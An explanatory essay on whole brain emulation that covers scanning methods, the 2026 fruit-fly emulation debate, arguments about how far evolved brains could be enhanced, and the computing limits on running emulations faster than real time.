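# How Far Emulated Human Brains Could Be Improved Without Becoming Something Else

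## What a brain emulation is and what improving it could mean

A brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the processing of one particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. The idea is also called whole brain emulation or, informally, uploading. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, or even a fly's. Any view about how far engineers could improve such a program must therefore rely on indirect evidence from neuroscience, pharmacology, computing, artificial neural networks and philosophy.

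### From a scan to a running program

Most later work starts from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the process it describes, technicians slice a preserved brain and image every slice finely enough to show the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to the next. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, lists the cells, their types and their connections, and estimates the strength of each connection. Finally, a computer runs mathematical models of all these cells together and links them to a simulated body in a simulated environment.

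The goal is to emulate a particular individual's brain. To meet the relevant success criterion, an emulation's activity must resemble that of the original brain more than that of any other, and the emulation must keep most of the original's memories and skills. Sandberg and Bostrom set aside whether it would also be conscious or the same person.

They also drew a line between emulation and simulation that the field still uses. Suppose a brain has a state x(t) that changes with its inputs I and produces outputs O:

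x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system with state X and rule F simulates the brain if its outputs match the brain's within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f once the program's states are matched to the brain's. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

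This method does not require knowing how thought arises from neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish functional understanding (why a piece of cortex is organised as it is) from knowledge of detail (how it is organised and how it responds to signals), and they argue that emulation mainly needs knowledge of detail. For example, if rhythmic firing turns out to bind concepts together, a correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythm even if its builders don't know what the rhythm is for.

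They acknowledge that the argument has limits. Builders need some theory to tell them which features to scan and how to test the result. Emulation is also feasible only if builders can ignore the physics below some level of detail without affecting behaviour, just as someone emulating an old computer can ignore the currents in its chips. Participants in an informal poll at their 2007 workshop placed that level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals.

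The people who build the first emulation may therefore not know how it works, which could make it hard to improve.

### Forward dynamics and update rules

Two sets of rules govern a brain, and they run at different paces. Forward dynamics are the rules by which neurons respond to their inputs from moment to moment. Update rules are the rules by which neurons and synapses change over hours and days, and so by which a brain learns. (Sandberg and Bostrom's own phrase "local update rules" means forward dynamics.) Split the brain's state into a fast part v, the voltages and firing, and a slow part w, the synapses and their strengths, and the two look like this:

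v(t+1) = a(I, v(t), w(t))  (forward dynamics)
w(t+1) = b(v(t), w(t))  (update rules)

Neuroscientists know far more about how neurons carry signals than about how synapses change. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the website LessWrong, sorts these processes by timescale. Signals travel through neurons in milliseconds, and experiments have confirmed the equations that describe them for decades. Synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes to hours, and form and disappear over days to weeks. The slower the process, the more molecular machinery it depends on and the less it has been studied. A large part of the difficulty is that the methods that resolve single synapses destroy the tissue, so they can capture each synapse only once. Researchers need at least two measurements of a synapse to work out the rule by which it changes.

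Most brain models so far set w(t+1) = w(t), which freezes the synapses. Since old memories sit largely in existing synapses, a frozen human emulation could presumably recognise a friend or finish a sentence. But if it were told a stranger's name, it would remember the name only as long as the activity carrying it lasted. The memo's estimate that such an emulation would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes is inferred from the timescales, since no frozen human emulation has ever existed. According to the memo, an emulation with slightly wrong update rules would still be a recognisable person, but its learning, emotions and personality would drift, much as they might under a long course of drugs.

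### Where the field stands in late 2026

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. The volunteer project OpenWorm, which began in 2011, has simulated basic locomotion. Its successor, BAAIWorm (2024), models 136 of the neurons in fine detail and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles, which crawls in a realistic zigzag. The model's synapses do not change as it runs, and it is not a copy of any particular worm.

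Forty years with a complete map of the worm's neurons have not been enough, which Zanichelli and colleagues attribute to missing data. The map shows which neurons touch, but it leaves out most of the cells' electrical properties and the strengths of the synapses. The best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons at once. No simulation includes neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the worm relies on heavily.

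In 2024 a consortium completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, and Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a computer simulation. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, leaks charge and fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. When the simulation receives a sugar signal, the neurons that drive feeding become active, as they do in real flies.

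On 8 March 2026 the head of Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup where Shiu leads engineering, announced that the company had uploaded a fly. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, added that the fly had no plasticity and could not form long-term memories. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, gives a fuller technical account. Events in a virtual world activate sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model, which then runs for 15 milliseconds. The program reads a handful of the neurons that descend from brain to body and converts their activity into commands such as "turn" or "groom". Controllers already trained to imitate a real fly's movements carry out the commands, and the loop starts again.

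So the brain model picks the behaviour and other software performs it. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that a three-line script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could have produced much the same video. Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and colleagues made the point by experiment in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a model of the worm's wiring to a virtual fly body and trained a network to translate between the two, and the fly walked even though its brain model was a worm's. Shiu conceded to The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly".

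The sphinx proves that walking is a useless test of whether Eon's brain model is right, though it does not prove the model wrong. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* proposes the better test of comparing the model's activity with that of living flies, neuron by neuron.

The field has advanced since March. In September, researchers published a complete wiring map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) puts it at more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Eon's fly lacked a nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which turns commands into leg movements. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) followed in October. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026), published in November, showed that a whole-brain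 fly model can learn to tell good smells from bad, though this is a small part of what a fly's synapses do over its life.

The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged at synaptic resolution is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. In 2024 a team at Fudan University ran a simulation with all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the simulation covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of natural speed, with wiring guessed from a coarse MRI scan and far too few synapses. Stanford University announced a project in November that will train an AI model on some 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Such a model could predict a lot about brains, but it would be a simulation rather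 than an emulation because it would not contain anyone's wiring.

The most thorough survey is still the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues (one of whom, Shiu, holds equity in Eon). They rated existing brain models on ten dimensions and found none that scored well on all of them. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The report's companion website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), sets a minimum for an emulation: nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the synapses, a diversity of cell types, and timing as fine as neural firing. This list omits plasticity, but Schons, who led the project, includes it in his own list and says no existing model has every item on it.

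Schons expects the first human emulation within decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate. The LessWrong memo argues that even superintelligent AI would probably need a year or so to produce one, because physically slicing, staining and imaging a brain takes time.

### What digital access gives

An emulation would be a very large set of numbers together with rules for changing them. Whoever controlled the computer could:

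- read any part of its state, such as the strength of one synapse, without disturbing the rest
- write a new value into any part
- pause it and start it again
- save its complete state and restore that state later
- copy it
- repeat a run exactly

Modellers already use several of these powers. *OpenWorm* describes creating "knockouts", animals that lack some component, as effortless in a simulation. When the BAAIWorm team deleted the synapses between neurons from their model, the simulated worm's forward motion got worse.

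Exact repetition is the least obvious power. It requires the program to start from the same saved state, receive the same inputs, draw the same sequence of random numbers and do its arithmetic in the same order. Otherwise small differences grow, since, as Sandberg and Bostrom note, even three neurons can behave chaotically. If these conditions hold, an experimenter can rerun an afternoon of someone's life with one number changed and know that the change caused every difference between the two afternoons. No experiment on a living person can isolate a cause nearly as well, though the experimenter would still be far from knowing why the change had those effects.

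People can also adjust only what the model includes. The neurons in Shiu's fly brain model have no dopamine receptors, so there are none to adjust. An emulation that used simple spiking neurons would have far fewer adjustable settings than one that also simulated the brain's chemistry.

### Changes to an emulation, from shallow to deep

Andregg's announcement describes a successful upload as one that would "feel like you", be editable, and be able to run faster than real time. Improving an upload can conflict with keeping it like the original person, and how much depends on the edit.

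An enhancement is a change that raises a capacity above its normal healthy range or adds a new capacity. Repairing stroke damage does not count. An enhancement need not be good for the person overall. For example, perfect recall would be an enhancement of memory even if it meant remembering every insult. The possible changes fall into a rough order of depth, meaning how much they disturb the scanned brain's own organisation.

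| Change | What it alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The clock time that each step takes | The emulation lives 1,000 hours in one |
| Memory | How much the emulation can store, or for how long | Unused synapses weaken more slowly, so a language learned at twenty is still fluent at sixty |
| Tuning | Numerical settings, with the wiring left alone | One type of dopamine receptor acts 10% more strongly |
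| Enlargement | The number of parts of an existing kind | The prefrontal cortex gains a tenth more neurons, wired like their neighbours |
| Redesign | The kinds of parts, or their arrangement | An engineered store replaces the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories |

An emulation's speed is usually given as its speed factor, which is subjective time, as measured by its own mental processing, divided by clock time. In the example, the speed factor is 1,000. A high speed factor affects the hardware requirements, but at this depth it does not change the mind.

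The lower boundaries are not sharp. The memory example changes an update rule, so it also counts as tuning, and enlargement is the mildest form of redesign. Tuning can change a network greatly if it adjusts enough numbers. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) describes a network that keeps the fly's wiring fixed and trains one number for each connection. After training, it can add 38 and 45. Although its wiring is unchanged, it would be odd to call it an improved fly.

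A better mind is also different from better equipment. An emulated chemist gets more done with a faster search engine, but remains the same chemist when it is taken away. Similarly, a thousand copies of one chemist make a large laboratory in which nobody is cleverer than the original. Whether a device is equipment or a change to the mind depends on how it connects to the mind. A calculator is a tool if the emulation reads it on a virtual desk, but a redesign if it feeds its answers straight into the neurons that handle number.

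There are two main views on how far down the table anyone could usefully go. One is that evolution left brains hard to understand, with parts so dependent on each other that a change which helps one capacity will usually harm several more. If so, emulations might run fast and in great numbers, but their minds would stay close to the human minds they came from.

The other camp holds that digital access removes the main obstacle, because researchers could alter any part of an emulation, test the change on a copy and throw away the failures. Improved emulations could then help look for further improvements, and each improvement would make the next one easier to find.

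## Why evolved brains may leave little room for improvement

The pessimistic view rests on three premises: each part of a brain fits the other parts as they are now, evolution has already made the easy improvements, and nobody understands the whole well enough to predict how changing one part will affect the rest. If all three are true, most changes to a healthy brain will do harm. Emulating the brain will not help by itself, because an emulation reproduces the brain's organisation, including the complicated dependencies between its parts.

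### Parts that fit each other

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, gave a well-known version of the argument in 2009. He pointed out that each part of the brain evolved in an environment made up largely of the rest of the brain. A region that receives signals from the frontal cortex, for example, evolved alongside a frontal cortex of a certain size. If someone enlarges the frontal cortex, its signals may swamp the others that region receives, even if every frontal neuron works perfectly. Evolution has tested human brains over thousands of generations, but this makes them reliable only under the conditions they were tested in. Yudkowsky cited psychosis as evidence that the safe range is narrow, since a slight neurotransmitter imbalance may be enough to cause it.

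Yudkowsky also expected problems to accumulate, since each change moves the brain further outside the range that evolution tested. Even if later changes were no riskier than earlier ones, ten changes that each had an independent 90% chance of doing no harm would all be harmless with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. With an emulation, an engineer can avoid this compounding by restoring the last good state after a bad change, but only if somebody notices the harm. Yudkowsky worried about forms of madness that take a while to appear and goals that shift gradually.

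He thought a sufficiently capable AI could improve a brain by changing one part and adjusting everything that depended on it. People lack the knowledge to do the same.

In *The Age of Em*, a book about a future society of emulations, the economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion by analogy with software. An emulator lets an old program run on a new computer without anyone understanding the program, but it doesn't make the program easier to improve.

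Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange, asks the reader to imagine dozens of tangled financial programs from decades ago, available only as object code, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from what the programmer wrote. Object code lacks the programmer's comments and usually the names that would show what each part is for. The owner can change any bit of it, but it is hard to know which bits to change. Hanson thinks it would be very hard even to extract a generic financial system from all those examples. Programs also get harder to change as they age. In a 2025 conversation reported in Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, he says that every new feature of a large program adds dependencies, until rewriting the program costs less than patching it again. If brains are like this, they have been accumulating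 patches for hundreds of millions of years.

Rafal Smigrodzki, Hanson's opponent in the 2016 exchange, replied that brains are modular and organise themselves. He argued that a few principles, acting on experience, produce an enormous amount of detailed structure, so an engineer would need to learn only the principles. As an example of modularity, he cited brain-machine interfaces, which use a few hundred electrodes and some software to move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum and spinal cord. Hanson answered that many programs learn too, that object code can also be much larger than its source, and that one example does not show that brains are more modular than software.

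Smigrodzki is right that the principles must be compact, because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses. But a scan records an adult's finished wiring, not the process that grew it. Someone who knew the principles might be able to grow a new brain but would still have little idea how to revise a scanned one. The interfaces show that engineers can bypass part of a brain and get a cruder version of what it did, but not that they can improve it.

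### Whether evolution left easy gains

*Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) states the evolutionary argument as a law: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The law is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically raised intelligence does not last. The reasoning is that if a simple mutation made people much cleverer with no drawback, it would probably have occurred already and spread. Since it has not spread, it must have a drawback.

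The law covers only simple changes. Yudkowsky acknowledged that engineers could design packages of changes that are each harmful alone but compensate for one another, which evolution would take a very long time to assemble. He also pointed out that a change that makes someone's genes less likely to spread may not harm the person.

This argument is in tension with the one about interdependence. In 1996 Yudkowsky supported the law by supposing that human intelligence is too recent to contain many tightly interdependent mechanisms, so evolution could still improve it one mutation at a time. By 2009 he was stressing how tightly the parts depend on each other. If the later view is right, evolution must have missed many improvements, because it cannot make five changes at once when each is harmful alone. Many might still be available, but finding them would require knowing which changes belong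 together. So the pessimistic case depends mostly on human ignorance, and it would be much weaker if digital access could remove that ignorance.

In *The Deformed Transformed*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey doubts that evolution pushed human capacities as far as they could go. He notes that some people are born with exceptional memory, strength or intelligence, and that fairly simple medical treatments seem able to raise particular abilities, so higher levels are biologically possible. If most people don't reach them, he reasons, doing so must not have been an evolutionary advantage overall.

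Evolution may have left people with some weaknesses because the stronger abilities have hidden drawbacks. Humphrey prefers a stranger explanation, that a weakness can be useful because it forces people to find a better method. His main example is an experiment by Donald Farrer, who showed three chimpanzees a sample picture above a row of four others and rewarded them for touching the one that matched. There were 24 displays, and each row always came with the same sample, so the animals could either learn the rule or memorise the right answer for each row. Once they were scoring 90%, Farrer hid the sample. They still scored between 90% and 100%, so they must have memorised the rows. Humphrey suggests that our ancestors had this kind of memory too, and that losing it pushed them to look for rules, which also work in new situations.

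This is weak evidence for a theory of human evolution. It comes from three chimpanzees, and Humphrey assumes without testing that people would fail at the same memorising. But the possibility matters for anyone editing an emulation, because they might raise one ability above the normal human level and weaken another that nobody thought to test.

### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned this sort of reasoning into a test for proposed enhancements in *The Wisdom of Nature*, updated in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe 2021). For each proposal, they ask why we have not already evolved to be that way if it would be beneficial. A satisfactory answer removes one reason for suspicion, though the change could still fail for other reasons. If there is no answer, the change probably has a drawback that nobody has spotted.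 They wrote about biological humans, but each of their three kinds of answer also applies to emulations in some form.

**Altered tradeoffs.** Evolution balanced benefits and drawbacks for hunter-gatherers, and that balance may now be wrong because resources or demands have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, or 60% in newborns. A baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal, and a longer childhood used to increase the risk of dying before adulthood. Bostrom and colleagues think plentiful food and caesarean sections have already loosened these limits for living people.

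An emulated brain's size isn't limited by a skull, a birth canal or the supply of food, though extra neurons would still cost money because each one needs memory and processing. Emulations would also face different demands from ancestral humans, who had to watch for predators. An emulated accountant, for example, needs to concentrate on a spreadsheet and might gladly give up some sense of smell to be better with numbers.

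Freeing an emulation from one biological constraint doesn't necessarily free it from others. For example, one function of sleep is to save energy, which an emulation doesn't need to do. But sleep has other functions that researchers understand poorly, and an emulation that reproduces the brain faithfully would probably need those too.

**Evolutionary incapacity.** Evolution may have been unable to produce a trait, however useful. It cannot produce some traits at all, such as silicon chips wired into the cortex. Others would require intermediate steps that reduce fitness. The human appendix, for example, can become dangerously infected, but a smaller one becomes infected more often, so evolution may be unable to eliminate it gradually. Still other traits have not had time to spread. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1%. It needs 9,200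 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it, or 230,000 years at 25 years a generation.

Some improvements are possible only on a computer, so evolution could not have produced them. No mutation could make neurons signal a thousand times faster, so the absence of such neurons is no argument against running an emulation that much faster. The same goes for a memory store that never loses a digit, although it would still have to work with the rest of the brain.

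Bostrom and colleagues add the condition that evolution must have been unable to get the same effect by any route. That rules out most tuning. A computer can make one type of dopamine receptor in an emulation act 10% more strongly by changing a number, which no animal can do. But evolution can get much the same effect through mutations that alter the receptor or how many of them a cell makes. Editing the brain digitally makes the change easier, but it doesn't explain why evolution never favored it.

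**Value discordance.** Evolution favoured traits that left more descendants, but people care about other things. Contraception is the clearest example. A happier disposition might be another, if discontent kept our ancestors striving. To meet the challenge on these grounds, someone who wants to improve memory has to explain how the change would have reduced our ancestors' reproduction, and then judge whether that effect is tolerable. Noting that our goals differ from evolution's isn't enough. Bostrom and colleagues mention a strain of mice, nicknamed Doogie, that researchers engineered to have better memory. The mice also turned out to be more sensitive to pain.

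Whether a change to an emulation is an improvement also depends on whose values are used to judge it. A company that runs emulated workers might accept duller friendships for them in return for longer concentration, but the workers might not.

### A worked case: a larger cortex

Enlarging the cortex looks like the most promising improvement. The cortex grew during human evolution, and it probably stopped growing because larger brains need more food and make birth harder. Bostrom and colleagues accept that a moderate increase in brain growth before birth would pass their test for living people. An emulation would pass more easily because it doesn't face either limit. It is still unclear how much a larger cortex would help, and whether anyone could add one to a fully developed brain.

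On average, people with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. The first MRI study reported a correlation of 0.51, but later estimates have mostly been much lower. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. Repeating the analysis with many other reasonable choices about which studies to include and how to combine them gave estimates from 0.10 to 0.37, three quarters of which were no higher than 0.26. Selective publication had probably inflated even these somewhat. Bostrom and colleagues had used a figure of about 0.4.

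A correlation of 0.24 means that brain size accounts for about 6% of the variation in intelligence (0.24 squared). People whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average, or roughly a tenth larger, score on average 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 IQ points higher. This evidence suggests that enlarging a brain by that much would add at most 3.6 points, and only if the whole correlation comes from size causing intelligence.

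Larger brains apparently make people somewhat more intelligent. Geneticists can test for this effect by comparing people who happened to inherit different variants of the genes that affect brain size. With this method, *Deciphering the influence of socioeconomic status on brain structure* (2025) found that greater brain volume raises cognitive ability. *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence*, another genetic study from 2025, estimated that one standard deviation more cortical surface area raises intelligence by 0.13 standard deviations, or about two IQ points. It also estimated that one standard deviation more intelligence raises surface area by 0.31 standard deviations, a larger effect.

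The location of the extra cortex also seems to matter. In the same study, a larger prefrontal area raised intelligence, while a larger superior parietal area, towards the back of the brain, lowered it. Among autistic children in *Brain volumes, cognitive, and adaptive skills in school-age children with Down syndrome* (2024), those with a larger cerebrum had lower general ability. This is a correlation in a clinical group, so the larger size may not be the cause, but it is a reason not to assume that bigger is always better.

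Yudkowsky himself cited Williams syndrome, in which a stretch of chromosome 7 is missing, as a warning about changing the brain's proportions. People with the syndrome are extremely sociable and often talk fluently, but they have great trouble with shapes and arithmetic. Following the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, Yudkowsky suggested that the back of their cortex is unusually small while the frontal lobes are spared, so frontal signals, including social ones, override others too often. If so, enlarging the frontal lobes of a normal brain might have a similar effect.

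But a simpler explanation is that the missing stretch contains more than twenty genes, whose loss may affect behaviour directly, whatever it does to the brain's proportions. People with the syndrome are also less verbally gifted than they seem, since they make characteristic grammatical errors. Williams syndrome illustrates how an imbalance might work, but it is weak evidence that imbalances actually work that way.

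Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that engineers could preserve the balance between brain regions by adding neurons to all of them in the same proportion, and then experiment with relative sizes. Limits on space and energy constrained evolution, so the fact that it didn't produce such a brain is no sign that the brain wouldn't work.

But it is not obvious what "the same proportion" means for connections. Suppose a network has N neurons with k synapses each, and engineers double N. They have two simple options:

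- Keep k the same. Any two neurons are then half as likely to be connected, and the network becomes sparser.
- Keep the likelihood of a connection the same. Each neuron then has 2k synapses, the total rises from Nk to 4Nk, and every neuron receives twice as much input unless the engineers weaken the synapses to compensate.

Either choice changes the forward dynamics. In a growing brain, such matters are resolved during development, but the engineers would have to decide them by hand.

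The new neurons would also start without any learned information. A person with a naturally large brain has been learning with it since childhood, but the emulation would get its extra cortex as an adult, and no scan could supply the strengths of the new synapses. Copying those strengths from neighbouring neurons would mostly duplicate existing knowledge. Any gain would therefore have to come from later learning, which depends on accurate rules for updating synapses, the part of the brain that neuroscientists understand least. The correlations and genetic studies cover only brains that grew large naturally, so they provide little evidence about the effects of enlarging an adult brain.

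A modest enlargement is therefore reasonable to try, though it would be expected to add a few IQ points at best. There is no human evidence on a cortex twice the normal size, and extrapolating from the small differences between people would be guesswork.

### Surviving the loss of half a brain

Hemispherectomy suggests that brains are less fragile than the argument implies. In this operation, surgeons remove or disconnect one of the two cerebral hemispheres, usually in a child with severe epilepsy that drugs cannot control. Many of these children go on to walk, talk and attend school, whereas an old financial program could not be expected to produce accounts with half its instructions removed. The children typically have a weak hand on the side opposite the operation and lose half of their field of vision. Many also have learning difficulties, some of which the epilepsy had already caused.

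Recovery from hemispherectomy shows that a brain can keep working after a large change, but not that it is ready for upgrades. The two hemispheres contain much the same kinds of parts, so the remaining one can take over using machinery it already has, arranged in the usual way. The operation therefore doesn't test how a brain copes with parts it never had. Patients often do better than before because their seizures stop, but they don't gain abilities beyond the healthy range.

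Robustness can even make a brain harder to improve. Neurons adjust their own sensitivity to keep their activity within bounds. This helps after an injury, but it would also tend to cancel a deliberate change.

A brain that can reorganise itself after a loss might also adapt to an addition, if the addition came slowly enough. But children recover best from such losses, and they do so by relearning. An emulated adult would have less of this flexibility, and an emulation whose synapses could not change would have almost none.

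Hemispherectomy more directly supports the idea that parts of an emulated brain could be removed. Hanson has suggested that human brains contain many overlapping tools, and that for many jobs it might be possible to cut 50% to 90% of an emulation's brain modules before its performance suffered too much. Such an emulation would be cheaper to run, but it would be no better at the job and would have lost most of its other abilities.

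### How strong the presumption is

In the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Darwin Escape* (2011), the neuroscientist Randal Koene disputes the claim that human drives are so closely fitted to survival that any significant change to them would be fatal. Koene pictures every combination of traits as a point in a landscape, with height standing for fitness to survive. Almost every step leads down if people live on a sharp peak, but many steps are harmless if they live on a broad plateau. Nobody knows which it is, but people differ a good deal in temperament and most of them get by. Our ancestors had different brains and presumably different drives, and a continuous line of survivors connects them to us. Koene sees no reason why the line should end here, and would focus on finding ways to experiment that fail as rarely as possible.

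The existence of plateaus, where changes do no harm, is a good argument against the view that all change is ruinous. It is less help to someone who wants a cleverer emulation, because most changes on a plateau do no good either. The line of survivors also took millions of years to evolve, and it does not include the many variants that failed.

Koene's objection that evolution is not an optimiser weakens the evolutionary optimality challenge less than it weakens Algernon's law. Bostrom and colleagues answer a similar criticism from the philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan by pointing out that their method is meant to find where evolution fell short. Someone who overrates evolution will reject some good ideas, but can have more confidence in those that pass. They treat an unanswered challenge as a reason for caution, not a veto, and good results from trials or from a closely similar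 system can outweigh it.

We should therefore doubt a proposed improvement if nobody can explain why evolution didn't already make it, and how much depends on the change. We have a complete explanation of why evolution never made brains run faster. We also have a good explanation of why brains stopped gaining neurons, but it doesn't cover the problem of fitting new cortex into an adult brain. We usually can't explain why evolution didn't make a receptor stronger, so anyone who proposes doing so should be able to say what drawbacks it will have.

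## Running an emulation faster than real time

Running an emulation faster disturbs its mind less than any other change, because the program stays the same. The rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) computes each state of the brain from the previous state x(t) and the input I, without referring to an outside clock. If a computer applies the rule a thousand times faster and the inputs also arrive a thousand times faster, the brain goes through the same states in the same order, so the emulation could not tell that anything had changed.

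A sped-up emulation behaves as it did before only if every process speeds up by the same factor, because brains depend on timing. Suppose a neuron fires only when two signals reach it within 5 milliseconds of each other, and the signals take 10 and 12 milliseconds to arrive. At a speed factor of 1,000, the signals take 10 and 12 microseconds and the window shrinks to 5 microseconds, so the neuron still fires. If engineers sped up only the first pathway, so that its signal arrived after 2 milliseconds, the gap would grow to 10 milliseconds and the neuron would not fire. Such a selective change would be a form of tuning, and would carry the same risks of disrupting parts that depend on each other.

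Slower processes, including plasticity, hormonal changes and the daily rhythm of sleep, must also speed up by the same factor. At a thousandfold speedup, a virtual sun that followed real time would rise once every thousand subjective days.

Running an emulation faster also makes the effects of any mistakes in it appear sooner. If slightly wrong update rules would noticeably change someone's personality over a year at real-time speed, the same change would take less than nine hours at a speed factor of 1,000. The emulation is no less accurate per subjective hour, but the people looking after it have much less time to notice the change.

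### The time available for each step

Simulators of spiking neurons typically advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. To run at s times real time, the computer must calculate each step and pass on the resulting spikes within 100/s microseconds.

| Speed factor | Clock time per step | Distance light travels in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 30 km |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 6 km |
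| 10 | 10 microseconds | 3 km |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | 300 m |
| 1,000 | 0.1 microseconds | 30 m |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 nanoseconds | 3 cm |

The 2026 LessWrong memo on brain emulation uses this budget to argue that emulations would run at roughly human speed. It assumes about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common processor in AI data centres. Each chip would handle 4.3 million neurons and take about 11 microseconds to calculate a step. At a speed factor of 5, 9 microseconds per step remain for communication. At 10, the calculation alone takes longer than the time available for the step. The memo therefore puts the maximum speed factor at about 5.

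Adding chips would shorten the calculation because each would handle fewer neurons, but it would not shorten the network delay. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a message on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, takes 1.07 microseconds per hop. At a speed factor of 100, that is already longer than the time available for one simulation step. According to the memo, adding processors beyond this point would not help.

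That conclusion is too strict, because most spikes don't have to arrive by the next step. A spike takes time to travel along the axon, the fibre that carries it to other neurons, and a simulator has to reproduce that delay anyway. If the shortest delay between neurons on two machines is D steps, each machine can run for D steps before they have to exchange spikes, so a message has D × 100/s microseconds to arrive.

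Feng and colleagues designed their simulator to use this slack. It first sends the spikes that are due immediately, then uses the remaining time to send spikes due in later steps while the processors keep calculating. In their model of a whole human brain, the delays averaged 75.7 steps. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds and a speed factor of 1,000, an average message would have 7.6 microseconds to arrive, enough for seven hops.

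The shortest delay matters as well as the average, because one late spike can hold up the whole emulation, and the shortest delay in the same model was a single step. Engineers would have to keep neurons connected by very short delays on the same chip. That should often be possible, because the shortest delays are mostly between neighbours, but nobody has shown that it can work for every such connection in a human brain.

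### How fast simulations run today

The best evidence comes from simulations of a standard test circuit that represents a square millimetre of cortex, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. In 2019 the fastest simulation ran in real time. The best speeds since then have been 1.9 times real time on ordinary processors (2022), 3.7 times on a graphics processor (2023) and 20 times on a cluster of reprogrammable chips (2023). Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, reached the current record of 22.7 times real time with four Graphcore processors, which keep fast memory beside each of their 1,472 cores.

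At that speed a step lasts 4.4 microseconds. Delivering spikes to their targets took the largest share of the time, and updating the neurons took the smallest. When Schöfmann and colleagues doubled the number of processors to eight, the simulation slowed to a speed factor of 15.6 at best. The circuit was small enough that keeping everything close together mattered more than extra computing power.

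*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) and *OACM* (2026) also identify communication between machines as a main bottleneck in large simulations. Researchers hope to run the test circuit at 100 times real time, and *Constructive community race* (2025), which reviews work on the circuit, cites a communication design meant to reach that speed.

The test circuit has about a millionth as many neurons as a human brain. Fudan University's full-scale simulation ran at 1/120th of natural speed. The LessWrong memo's target of five times natural speed is 600 times faster, with only about 40% more processors and more detailed neurons. Newer chips would provide part of that speedup, but better software would have to provide the rest. The memo's main software improvement is to update each synapse only when a spike arrives. Published tests of that method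 used networks running on a single processor.

Extra hardware can speed up a large brain model almost proportionally. When Feng and colleagues quadrupled the hardware running their whole-brain model, from 4,608 nodes to 18,432, it ran almost 3.8 times as fast. Returns fell sooner for a model of half a brain, which ran only about 5.7 times as fast on eight times the hardware because the processors no longer had enough calculation to do while messages were in transit.

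The model's synapses are random and never change, so the computer can regenerate them from a formula when it needs them. In a test on part of the model, regenerating them and using a more compact index cut memory use to about a fifth. An emulation would have to store its synapses, because a particular person's synapses don't follow a formula.

### What an emulation would cost to run

Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. Estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 calculations per second.

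The LessWrong memo assumes one plausible level of detail, with five electrical compartments per neuron and synapses that respond to recent activity. Recalculating 170 trillion synapses at every step would take about 1.4 × 10^19 calculations per second, and allowing for plasticity roughly doubles this. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive and storing numbers less precisely reduces the total to about 6 × 10^17 calculations per second, which about 5,000 H100s could handle in real time.

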